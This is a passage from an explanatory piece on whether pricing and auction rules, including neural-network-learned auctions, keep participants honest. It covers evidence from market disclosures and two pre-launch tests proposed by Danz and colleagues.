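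If a seller sets reserve prices based on earlier bids, a short description of a single week's auction would be accurate for that week but would mislead regular bidders, whose bids also affect later reserves. An honest explanation would have to cover the whole series of auctions, even though that would show bidders how to game the rule.

With personalised prices and drivers' pay, people can usually tell how to respond to an offer, because they only have to decide whether it is worth it to them. But they can't see whether others are getting a better deal, and research on honest reporting offers little evidence on that. Disclosures in real markets provide better evidence, though it is mixed. The notice on credit card bills barely changed repayments, while the published comparison of Instacart's prices led to the end of the price tests.

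The results on payment rules are a particular warning for learned auctions. Training penalises a network when bidders can profit by lying, but not when lying costs them almost nothing, as in the urn experiment. Bidders in such an auction could stop bidding honestly for any number of reasons, and the seller's revenue could change a great deal even if the measured regret was accurate.

Danz and colleagues propose two tests that a designer could run before launch. In the first, the designer gives some people full information about the incentives and checks whether they are more honest than people without it. In the second, the designer shows people only the payoffs, with no mention of bids or beliefs, and checks whether most pick the option that is best according to the theory. Both tests need only a few hundred volunteers and a working copy of the rule, so a company could run them on a neural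 network as easily as on a second-price auction.
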